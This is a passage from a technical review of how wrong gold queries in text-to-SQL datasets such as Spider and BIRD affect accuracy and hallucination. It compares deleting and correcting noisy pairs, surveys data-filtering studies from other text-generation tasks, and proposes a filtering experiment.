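To measure how well SQLDriller works, Yang and colleagues checked 500 random pairs from each training set by hand. They judged 36.6% of the Spider gold queries and 54.4% of the BIRD ones to be wrong. SQLDriller flagged 81% of the wrong pairs in the Spider sample and 76% in the BIRD sample, along with 11% and 12% of the correct pairs. At the error rates in these samples, about 7,700 of the 16,428 pairs that Qin and colleagues started with were wrong, and their filter removed at most 12% of those wrong pairs.

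The join mistake recurs in over 150 pairs in Spider's training set, across more than 60 databases. These pairs use an ordinary join where the question requires a `LEFT JOIN`. Yang and colleagues gave ten similar questions about other databases to three leading systems trained on Spider's pairs, and all three made the same mistake every time. After being retrained on corrected pairs, the systems wrote the right queries.

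They then used SQLDriller to correct the full training sets and tested six systems on corrected test sets. For the three systems that use fine-tuning, the corrected pairs raised accuracy by 7.2 points for RESDSQL and 3.6 for Graphix-T5 on Spider, and by 6.5 for a 3-billion-parameter CodeS model on BIRD. The other three systems, which use training pairs as examples in a prompt, gained 3.2 to 3.7 points. The paper's headline figure of 13.6 points is larger because it also includes the effect of using SQLDriller to choose among several queries when a system answers a question.

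SQLDriller achieved these gains by roughly halving the number of wrong pairs. If accuracy rises in proportion to the share of wrong pairs removed, the filter in *ROUTE*, which removes at most 12% of them, would gain at most 0.8 to 1.6 points, and less if some of its rejections were mistaken. The models and tests differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the average gains of 0.55 and 0.08 points in *ROUTE* reflect how little the filter removed more than whether clean data help.

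### Deleting or correcting

The table shows what would remain of each of the two 500-pair samples after deleting every pair SQLDriller flagged, and what remains when the tool tries to correct pairs by replacing their gold queries instead.

| | Spider: correct | Spider: wrong | BIRD: correct | BIRD: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 317 | 183 (36.6%) | 228 | 272 (54.4%) |
| Flagged pairs deleted | 282 | 34 (10.8%) | 200 | 65 (24.5%) |
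| Gold queries replaced | 419 | 81 (16.2%) | 360 | 140 (28.0%) |

Deletion leaves a slightly cleaner set than correction, but far fewer correct pairs (200 instead of 360 for BIRD). Correction leaves more because the tool fixed over half of the wrong queries and made only 2.5% of the correct ones wrong in Spider and 4.4% in BIRD.

Deleting wrong pairs also removes proportionally more hard questions, because those pairs are more often wrong. In the Spider sample, 13% of the easy pairs had errors, compared with 64% of the hardest, and in the BIRD sample 85% of the hardest pairs were wrong. A filter that deleted every wrong pair and nothing else would cut the hardest questions from 23% of the BIRD sample to 7% of the pairs that remained. This could lower accuracy on hard questions even as the labels improve. Qin and colleagues raise a more general concern about balancing hard and easy examples.

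Correction only works if someone or something can write the right query. When SQLDriller failed to repair a wrong pair, it was usually because none of its ten candidates was correct. Yang and colleagues also tried discarding the human queries and had SQLDriller write all the gold queries. Only 58% of the resulting BIRD queries were correct, compared with 72% when it repaired the existing ones, and the CodeS model's accuracy was 1.7 points lower.

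Human experts can do better. Zhu and Kang drew 600 random pairs from BIRD's training set and corrected 372 of them, and a second person checked every correction. They then trained five models by reinforcement learning on each version of the set. Models trained on the original pairs were 5% to 12% less accurate. The two versions are the same size and have nearly the same questions, so neither the amount of data nor a shift toward easy questions can explain the difference.

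Zhu and Choi obtained similar results with a larger set of about 2,500 corrected pairs. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on these pairs was 11% to 16% more accurate on corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev than one trained on BIRD's original training data, and 12% to 14% more accurate on two parts of Spider 2.0. The same research group helped to correct both the training pairs and Mini-Dev, so a model could gain on Mini-Dev simply by learning the group's conventions, such as always returning ties. That is less likely to explain the gain on Spider 2.0, which comes from a different team. With an improved reward, a Kimi-K2.6 model trained on the corrected pairs reached 93.8% on the fully corrected Mini-Dev, slightly above the 93.0% that people scored on BIRD's test set.

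None of these experiments compares deleting wrong SQL pairs with correcting them, using the same model and data. Chen and Mueller made that comparison for other tasks, and correction usually worked better. For SQL, the evidence is much stronger for correction than for deletion, but the corrections also dealt with far more of the noise. A fair test would train the same model on four versions of a set whose wrong pairs are known, such as Zhu and Choi's: the original, one with the wrong pairs deleted, one with the same number of random pairs deleted, and one with the wrong pairs corrected.

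### How a faulty test set hides a gain

Wrong gold queries in a test set can make a real improvement look smaller. Let $e$ be the share of test questions with a wrong gold query, $a$ the model's accuracy on the other questions, and $m$ the share of the wrong gold results that the model reproduces. The measured score is

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

If cleaner training data raise $a$ by $\Delta a$ and change $m$ by $\Delta m$, the measured gain is

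$$\Delta\text{score} = (1-e)\,\Delta a + e\,\Delta m$$

Suppose that $e$ is 27%, the share of BIRD's development pairs that Wang and colleagues corrected, and that filtering raises the model's accuracy by 2 points.

| How often the model reproduces the wrong gold results | Measured gain |
|---|---|
| As often as before | +1.5 points |
| 3 points less often | +0.7 points |
| 6 points less often | −0.2 points |

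In the first row, about a quarter of the gain disappears because correct answers to the faulty questions get no credit. In the other rows, the model has also unlearned some of the annotators' habits, which lowers its test score further. In the last row, the drop is large enough that the better model scores below the worse one.

This penalty could be large. When Yang and colleagues corrected 810 of the 2,147 gold queries in Spider's test set, RESDSQL's score fell from 76.2% to 52.3%, a net loss of 513 questions. Only the scores on those 810 questions could have changed, so the model must have reproduced the wrong gold result on at least 513 of them, or 63%. If retraining lowered that rate by 20 points, the model would lose 7.5 points on the original test set, enough to cancel a gain like the one it achieved on the corrected set.

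Corrections can also move scores in the other direction, as they did for most of the systems that Jin and Zhu rescored. The effect depends on whether a system shares the annotators' habits. It may depend less on how thorough the corrections are, at least for the best system. Jin and Zhu made four corrected versions of their 100 questions, two of which changed only the gold queries, and CHESS came first on all four.

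The simplest case of the formula changes the estimated gain from the filter in *ROUTE* only slightly. If $m$ stayed the same and 27% of the gold queries were wrong in both development sets, the average gain would rise from 0.55 to 0.75 points on Spider and from 0.08 to 0.10 on BIRD. The filter would have a larger hidden benefit only if it made the model imitate the annotators' habits less, which is unlikely because the discriminator learned from the same gold queries. Rescoring the models' existing answers against a corrected development set would settle this without new training.

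## What filtering does to hallucination

Qin and colleagues don't report how often their models trained on filtered and unfiltered data invented a column, chose a wrong table or added an unnecessary join. Execution accuracy can't replace those counts, so their comparison can't test their reason for filtering, even if the gain in accuracy had been larger.

Researchers working on other kinds of text generation have counted hallucinations before and after cleaning the training data. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes a common method of scoring every training pair for hallucination, ranking the pairs, and dropping the worst. It recommends automatic cleaning for data with low or moderate noise. BIRD may be noisier than that, since expert audits found that more than half of the gold queries in its training set were wrong.

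### Restaurant descriptions with corrected inputs

The E2E dataset trains models to turn a list of up to eight attributes of a restaurant, such as its name, food and price range, into a short description. Crowd workers wrote the descriptions, and in up to 40% of the data, the description leaves out a listed attribute or adds an unlisted one. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, kept the descriptions and changed the lists to match. Their script looked for typical phrases and, if a description did not mention the price, for example, removed the price from the list. In a manual check of 200 corrected pairs, 19.5% still contained an error.

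They trained a system called TGen on the original data and on the corrected data. TGen can use a reranker, which chooses the candidate description that seems to fit the list best. With the reranker, training on the corrected data instead of the original reduced the error rate on the original test set by 97%, from 4.27% to 0.12% of attributes. But nearly all the errors were omissions. Unsupported additions, the only errors here that resemble hallucination, fell from 0.14% to 0.10% with the reranker and rose from 0.06% to 0.20% without it.

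Additions are hard to measure on the original test set because many of its lists already contain all eight attributes, so there is nothing to add. The corrected test set has more varied lists. Dušek and colleagues also trained TGen on data in which they corrected only the omissions or only the additions. The table gives errors on the corrected test set as a percentage of attributes, averaged over five training runs.

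| Corrected in the training data | Added, no reranker | Left out, no reranker | Added, with reranker | Left out, with reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.34 | 9.81 | 0.40 | 3.59 |
| Omissions only | 0.43 | 2.84 | 0.37 | 1.40 |
| Additions only | 0.02 | 11.58 | 0.05 | 3.23 |
| Both | 0.17 | 1.31 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

Correcting the additions in the training data removed about 90% of the additions in the model's output, while correcting the omissions hardly changed how many additions it made. Dušek and colleagues conclude instead that correcting omissions reduces both kinds of error. That is true of TGen with the reranker on the original test set, where additions fell from 0.14% to 0.06%, but without the reranker additions rose on both test sets.

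This is the closest match to the experiment proposed earlier for SQL, in which each copy of the training data would contain a different kind of noise. It supports the prediction that omissions in the training data mainly lead a model to omit information. If the same is true for SQL, deleting the pair about identifier 239 would help a model return both columns but would not stop it from inventing columns.

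The evidence has limits. Additions were rare even before cleaning, and a manual check of 400 descriptions found none. The script recognizes only the eight attributes, so it would miss other invented details, such as a garden. Correction also raised the number of distinct lists in the training data from 4,862 to 8,362, and that variety alone may have helped. In a second system, SC-LSTM, the total error rate on the original test set fell only from 31.5% to 29.4%, and additions rose from 2.8% to 3.9%.

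*A Simple Recipe towards Reducing Hallucination in Neural Surface Realisation* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2019) corrected the same dataset with a model instead of a script. The model first learned from the noisy pairs to predict a list from a description. It then relabeled the descriptions, trained further on the 40% of new labels it was most confident in, and repeated the process. Like the discriminator in *ROUTE*, it learned from the data it was judging. An automatic check found errors in 35.5% of the training pairs before relabeling and 16.3% afterward. Without the repeated rounds, 25.1% of the pairs had errors after relabeling.

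People then judged descriptions for a sample of 100 test items from models trained on the original and the relabeled data. Almost all of the improvement was in omissions, which fell from 50.7% to 3.4%. Additions fell from 4.0% to 2.7%, and contradictions from 0.7% to zero. Nie and colleagues define hallucination as irrelevant or contradictory content, which excludes omissions. By that definition, the hallucination rate fell from 4.7% to 2.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce in a sample of this size.

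Both projects changed the input, which is easy when the input is a list of attributes. In text-to-SQL the structured part is the output, so the equivalent would be rewriting the question to fit the gold query. The question about identifier 239 would then ask only for the number of inhabitants. The pair would be correct, but the training data would lose an example of a question that asks for two things.

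### Dropping the headlines with the highest loss

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, deleted examples instead of correcting them. They read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset for writing headlines from news text, and found that 35% contained a fact missing from the text the model sees. One headline adds that Microsoft's new software comes out on Thursday, which a model can fit only by learning to make up days.

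These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for fully supported ones, and they made up more than 80% of those with a loss above 40. Kang and Hashimoto therefore use the model's own loss to choose which examples to drop. They first train the model on all the examples, because losses are uninformative at the start. They then keep a running estimate of the cutoff for the fraction $c$ of examples with the highest loss, and skip every example above it.

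They justify this with a bound on the total variation distance between the model's distribution, $\hat p$, and that of human writers, $p_{\text{ref}}$. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outputs in common.

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p, p_{\text{ref}})^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\hat p) + 2c + c^2$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution of the examples that remain. Dropping examples the model can't fit shrinks the first term, but a larger $c$ increases the other two. Kang and Hashimoto used $c = 0.6$ for headlines, so those two terms add up to 1.56. The squared distance can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at this setting and becomes informative only when $c$ is below about 0.41.

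The case for the method therefore depends on the experiment. Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each generated headline appeared in the article. The new method averaged 3.79, against 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search, a standard way to find a high-probability output. Human headlines averaged only 3.63, since many contain facts that the article does not.

However, this version of the method also changed how the model answers. The model generated many headlines for each article and chose one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss, so the ratings don't separate the effect of that step from that of dropping training examples. When Kang and Hashimoto compared the two training methods with ordinary sampling, dropping examples raised a quality score based on human ratings from 0.58 to 0.70. But that score measures general quality, not just factual support.

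The filter also discarded a lot of good data. If 35% of all the headlines contain unsupported facts, at least 25 of every 60 dropped examples were fully supported.

Loss may still be better at finding pairs that cause hallucination than at finding wrong SQL. A fact that isn't in the input is hard to predict, so it tends to have a high loss. The same should be true of a gold query that filters on a code that isn't in the prompt. So a loss filter could miss many wrong pairs, such as the one about identifier 239, and still remove some of those most likely to cause hallucination.

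### Removing unfamiliar examples

The clearest reduction in hallucination comes from NOVA, a filter that selects the examples that best match what the model has already learned, without checking whether their labels are correct. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) based the method on the finding that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts encourages hallucination.

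For each instruction, the untuned model writes $K$ responses. NOVA first measures how much they differ, using the model's internal representation of each one. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of these representations, the spread is

$$F_{\text{ins}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma + \text{constant}$$

A small value means that the model keeps giving similar answers. NOVA then sorts the responses into groups with the same meaning and finds the group that best matches the stored response:

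$$F_{\text{res}} = \frac{k_{\text{target}}}{K}$$

where $k_{\text{target}}$ is the size of that group. If six of ten responses are in the group, $F_{\text{res}}$ is 0.6. Familiarity is $F_{\text{res}}$ divided by $F_{\text{ins}}$. A separate model, trained on 3,751 examples labeled by experts, scores each example's general quality. NOVA averages the two rankings and keeps only the top 5%, 10% or 15%.

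Si and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on parts of Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with responses by GPT-4. They measured hallucination with FactScore, the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports. They measured instruction following with MT-Bench, a set of general requests.

| Training examples | FactScore | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.9 | 64.3 |
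| 5% chosen by quality | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| 5% chosen by familiarity | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| 5% chosen by both (NOVA) | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Filtering by familiarity accounted for most of the factual gain. Used alone, it raised FactScore by 13.7 points but lowered instruction following by 15.7. Adding the quality score reduced the factual gain somewhat but restored instruction following. NOVA also improved results by 5.1 points on tests of long factual answers and by 7.2 on tests of answers that should follow retrieved documents.

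Part of the gain may come from training on much less data. Three earlier filters that look for high-quality or useful examples scored between 46.7 and 47.2 on the biographies when they kept 5% of the data, a gain more than half as large as NOVA's. NOVA's score fell to 48.1 when it kept 10% and 46.9 when it kept 15%. The main comparisons don't include a random 5% subset, so they can't show how much any small subset would help.

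NOVA's success does not confirm that noise causes hallucination, because whether an example is familiar does not determine whether it is correct. The table below applies the two kinds of filter to SQL, assuming each works perfectly.

| Gold query | Noise filter | Familiarity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the model would write something similar | Keeps | Keeps |
| Correct, but uses a window function the model rarely writes | Keeps | Drops |
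| Wrong, because it lacks a `DISTINCT` that the model would also omit | Drops | Keeps |
| Wrong, because it uses a column the model would not choose | Drops | Drops |

The filters disagree on the second and third rows. A familiarity filter would even protect the annotators' habits wherever the model shares them.

Another comparison in the same work suggests that better labels alone may do little to reduce hallucination. The responses in the original Alpaca came from an older, weaker model than GPT-4. Llama-3 scored 42.4 on the biographies after training on all of Alpaca, and 41.9 after training on Alpaca-GPT4. With Alpaca, it also did slightly better on the other two hallucination tests, although its instruction following was 12.4 points worse. Si and colleagues did not count the errors in either dataset, and GPT-4's responses may be more detailed as well as more accurate, so this is only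 weak evidence. It fits their warning that expert-level answers can contain more facts the model doesn't know.

### Manual cleaning and self-generated answers

*Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to prepare training data for a system that answers questions about a Samsung television using a passage retrieved from the manual. Llama-3 8B answered 534 questions written by people. One of the researchers then corrected the answers by hand, and two other models produced separate corrected versions. For a different kind of training set, Llama-3 8B or GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the answers, and GPT-4o cleaned the results.

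The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on each set. The FactScore results cover 50 test questions. Three linguistics students also checked 100 answers from most of the models. Half of those answers were to harder questions from customer forums.

| Training data | FactScore | Hallucinations in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 13 |
| Human questions, answers not cleaned | 88.0% | Not counted |
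| Human questions, answers cleaned by hand | 88.1% | 14 |
| Human questions, answers cleaned by GPT-4o | 89.7% | 13 |
| Human questions, answers cleaned by Llama-3 70B | 82.0% | Not counted |
| Questions and answers by GPT-4o | 91.2% | 9 |
| Questions and answers by Llama-3 8B | 92.1% | 7 |
| The same, plus 100 examples of declining to answer | 94.6% | 6 |

Cleaning by hand raised FactScore by only 0.1 points. Cleaning by GPT-4o raised it by 1.7, and cleaning by Llama-3 70B lowered it. None of the models trained on the human questions beat the untuned model. The students did not check the model trained on uncleaned answers, so there is no human count of how cleaning changed the number of hallucinations. The test is also small, so a difference of 14 against 7 hallucinations in 100 answers could be due to chance.

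A follow-up experiment gives stronger evidence about familiarity. For each passage, Lewis and colleagues compared two synthetic question-answer pairs, one by GPT-4o and one by Llama-3, by taking the difference in their perplexity (how unexpected the text is) under the untuned Llama-3. They then built two training sets, each with half its pairs from GPT-4o and half from Llama-3. One set contained the pairs that were more familiar relative to their alternatives, and the other the less familiar ones. The model trained on the more familiar pairs scored 91.0% on the 534 human questions, which were not in either training set, and the model trained on the less familiar pairs scored 88.3%. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.001). Both sets had the same mix of sources and the same cleaning method, so neither factor explains the result. The more familiar answers might also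 have been correct more often, but nobody checked.

For the last row of the table, Lewis and colleagues took 100 training questions, replaced the right passage for each with a random one, and had Llama-3 write a reply explaining that the passage did not contain the answer. In the students' check, the number of good responses rose from 82 to 91, but the number of hallucinated responses fell by only one, so most of the improvement had other causes. A text-to-SQL dataset could include similar examples of questions that the database can't answer, made by removing a needed table from the prompt and making a refusal the target.

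### Fluent errors after training on correct pairs

*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a text-to-SQL model trained largely on question-query pairs whose queries should all have been correct. Between 2021 and 2024, Wu led work at Apple on a system that answered business questions from a company database. People who knew the database wrote templates for the questions the system could answer and linked each template to the right table and columns. The system matched a user's request to a template, asked the user to confirm the resulting question, and compiled the SQL by fixed rules.

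The system logged every such question with its query. Wu calls these pairs "guaranteed correct by construction", because the compiler ran each query for its paired question. The team fine-tuned a language model on tens of thousands of them to write SQL directly. The model became usable for common questions but still made mistakes. Wu is concerned about fluent queries that use a plausible but wrong column and return a number of the right size. Nothing distinguished these answers from correct ones, and the team did not deploy the model.

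Wu excluded all performance data from the account, including figures for accuracy and hallucination, so readers cannot tell how common the errors were or whether the same model would have made more of them after training on noisy pairs. Besides compiler output, the training data included frequent questions that people had annotated by hand. The team also added random noise to the inputs to prepare the model for badly typed requests. If a compiler template names the wrong column, every pair made from it repeats the mistake.

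With those reservations, the case is evidence against the idea that clean pairs are enough to prevent hallucination. The database had many similar tables and overlapping categories of stores, so even a model trained only on correct queries could easily choose the wrong one. It is not evidence against the weaker claim that removing wrong pairs reduces hallucination somewhat.

### Counting hallucinations in SQL

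To measure such a reduction, researchers must count hallucinations in thousands of queries. In *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026) turned Qu and colleagues' six categories into fixed rules. A program extracts the tables, columns, joins and values from the model's query and compares them with the schema and the gold query. It counts each category at most once per query.

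| Category | What the rule flags | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Schema contradiction | A table or column that does not exist, or a column whose table the query does not include | Schema |
| Attribute overanalysis | A real table or column that the gold query does not use | Gold query |
| Value misrepresentation | A different filter value or type conversion | Gold query |
| Join redundancy | More joins than in the gold query | Gold query |
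| Clause abuse | An extra clause, such as `GROUP BY` or `LIMIT`, or an extra logical operator | Gold query |
| Mathematical delusion | Suspicious arithmetic, such as dividing integers without converting them first | Fixed patterns |

Four of the six rules treat the gold query as correct, so a correct answer can count as a hallucination if its test pair is noisy. As an example, we can apply the rules to the four queries considered at the beginning, assuming the question about identifier 239 is in the test set.

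| Model's query | Flags with the published gold query | Flags with the corrected gold query |
|---|---|---|
| Returns inhabitants and income | Attribute overanalysis | None |
| Returns only inhabitants | None | None |
| Returns inhabitants and an invented `AVG_WAGE` | Schema contradiction | Schema contradiction |
| Returns both, with a needless join | Attribute overanalysis, join redundancy | Attribute overanalysis, join redundancy |

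If scored against the published gold query, a model that learned to return both columns would appear to hallucinate more. The clause-abuse rule can also flag a correct query for using a `LEFT JOIN` that the question requires if the gold query uses an ordinary join. An experiment on filtering therefore needs a corrected test set for these four rules, as it does for execution accuracy.

Even a correct gold query is only one way to answer a question. If the gold query finds the highest income with `MAX` and a model instead sorts the rows and adds `LIMIT 1`, the rules would report clause abuse even though both queries return the same income. Moore and colleagues have not checked the rules against human judgments and describe their labels as indicators. They tested five commercial models on BIRD Mini-Dev, the set in which Jin and Zhu found errors in over half of the pairs. GPT-4o-mini rewrote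 the questions to match the gold queries, which should have removed some of the mismatches, but nobody checked the new questions.

The schema-contradiction rule is the most useful for testing the claim in *ROUTE*, because it doesn't depend on the gold query and covers the most obvious kind of invention. It would need a small change, because it flags backticks around names. Those are an error in PostgreSQL, which Moore and colleagues used, but are legal in SQLite, which the original Spider and BIRD use.

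None of the six rules detects an omission. A separate count could borrow the method of the restaurant study. If $P$ is the set of columns that the model's query returns and $G$ the set that a corrected gold query returns, then

$$\text{added} = |P \setminus G| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{missing} = |G \setminus P|$$

The query that returns only inhabitants adds nothing and omits one column. Counting additions and omissions separately would show whether a filter makes a model omit less, add less, or both.

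### A filtering experiment with this measure

To test how filtering affects hallucination, researchers could reuse the four training sets proposed earlier for testing accuracy (original, wrong pairs deleted, random pairs deleted, wrong pairs corrected) and add a fifth without the least familiar pairs. They would fine-tune the same model several times on each set, then count schema contradictions, the other categories and missing columns.

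If deleting wrong pairs reduced schema contradictions more than deleting random ones did, that would directly support the reasoning in *ROUTE*. If it reduced only missing columns, the filter would be useful but for a different reason. The fifth version would show whether unfamiliar pairs matter more than wrong ones, as the results for NOVA suggest they might. Since wrong pairs are often unfamiliar, the researchers should report how many pairs both kinds of deletion remove.

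The number of test questions also matters here. Suppose filtering lowers the share of a model's queries that contain a schema contradiction from 6% to 5%, with 3% of queries losing a contradiction and 2% gaining one. A paired test would need about 3,900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but the Spider and BIRD development sets together have 2,568. Researchers could add thousands of unlabeled questions with little effort, because the schema rule doesn't require a gold query.

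They would also have to decide whether to count invented columns in the first draft of a query, which would measure the effect of training, or in the final query, which would measure what reaches the user. With multi-step prompting, the models in *ROUTE* rewrite a query if it fails, and a query with a nonexistent column always fails. Rewriting would therefore remove many invented columns, whatever the model had learned from its training data. The draft also matters because Moore and colleagues found that several kinds of hallucination often reappeared in the final query after occurring in an earlier, simpler step.

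A first version of this experiment would need no new training. If Qin and colleagues still have the queries that their filtered and unfiltered models wrote for the two development sets, they could run the schema rule on them. That would give the first count of hallucinations for the filter they proposed, though the controls would still be needed.
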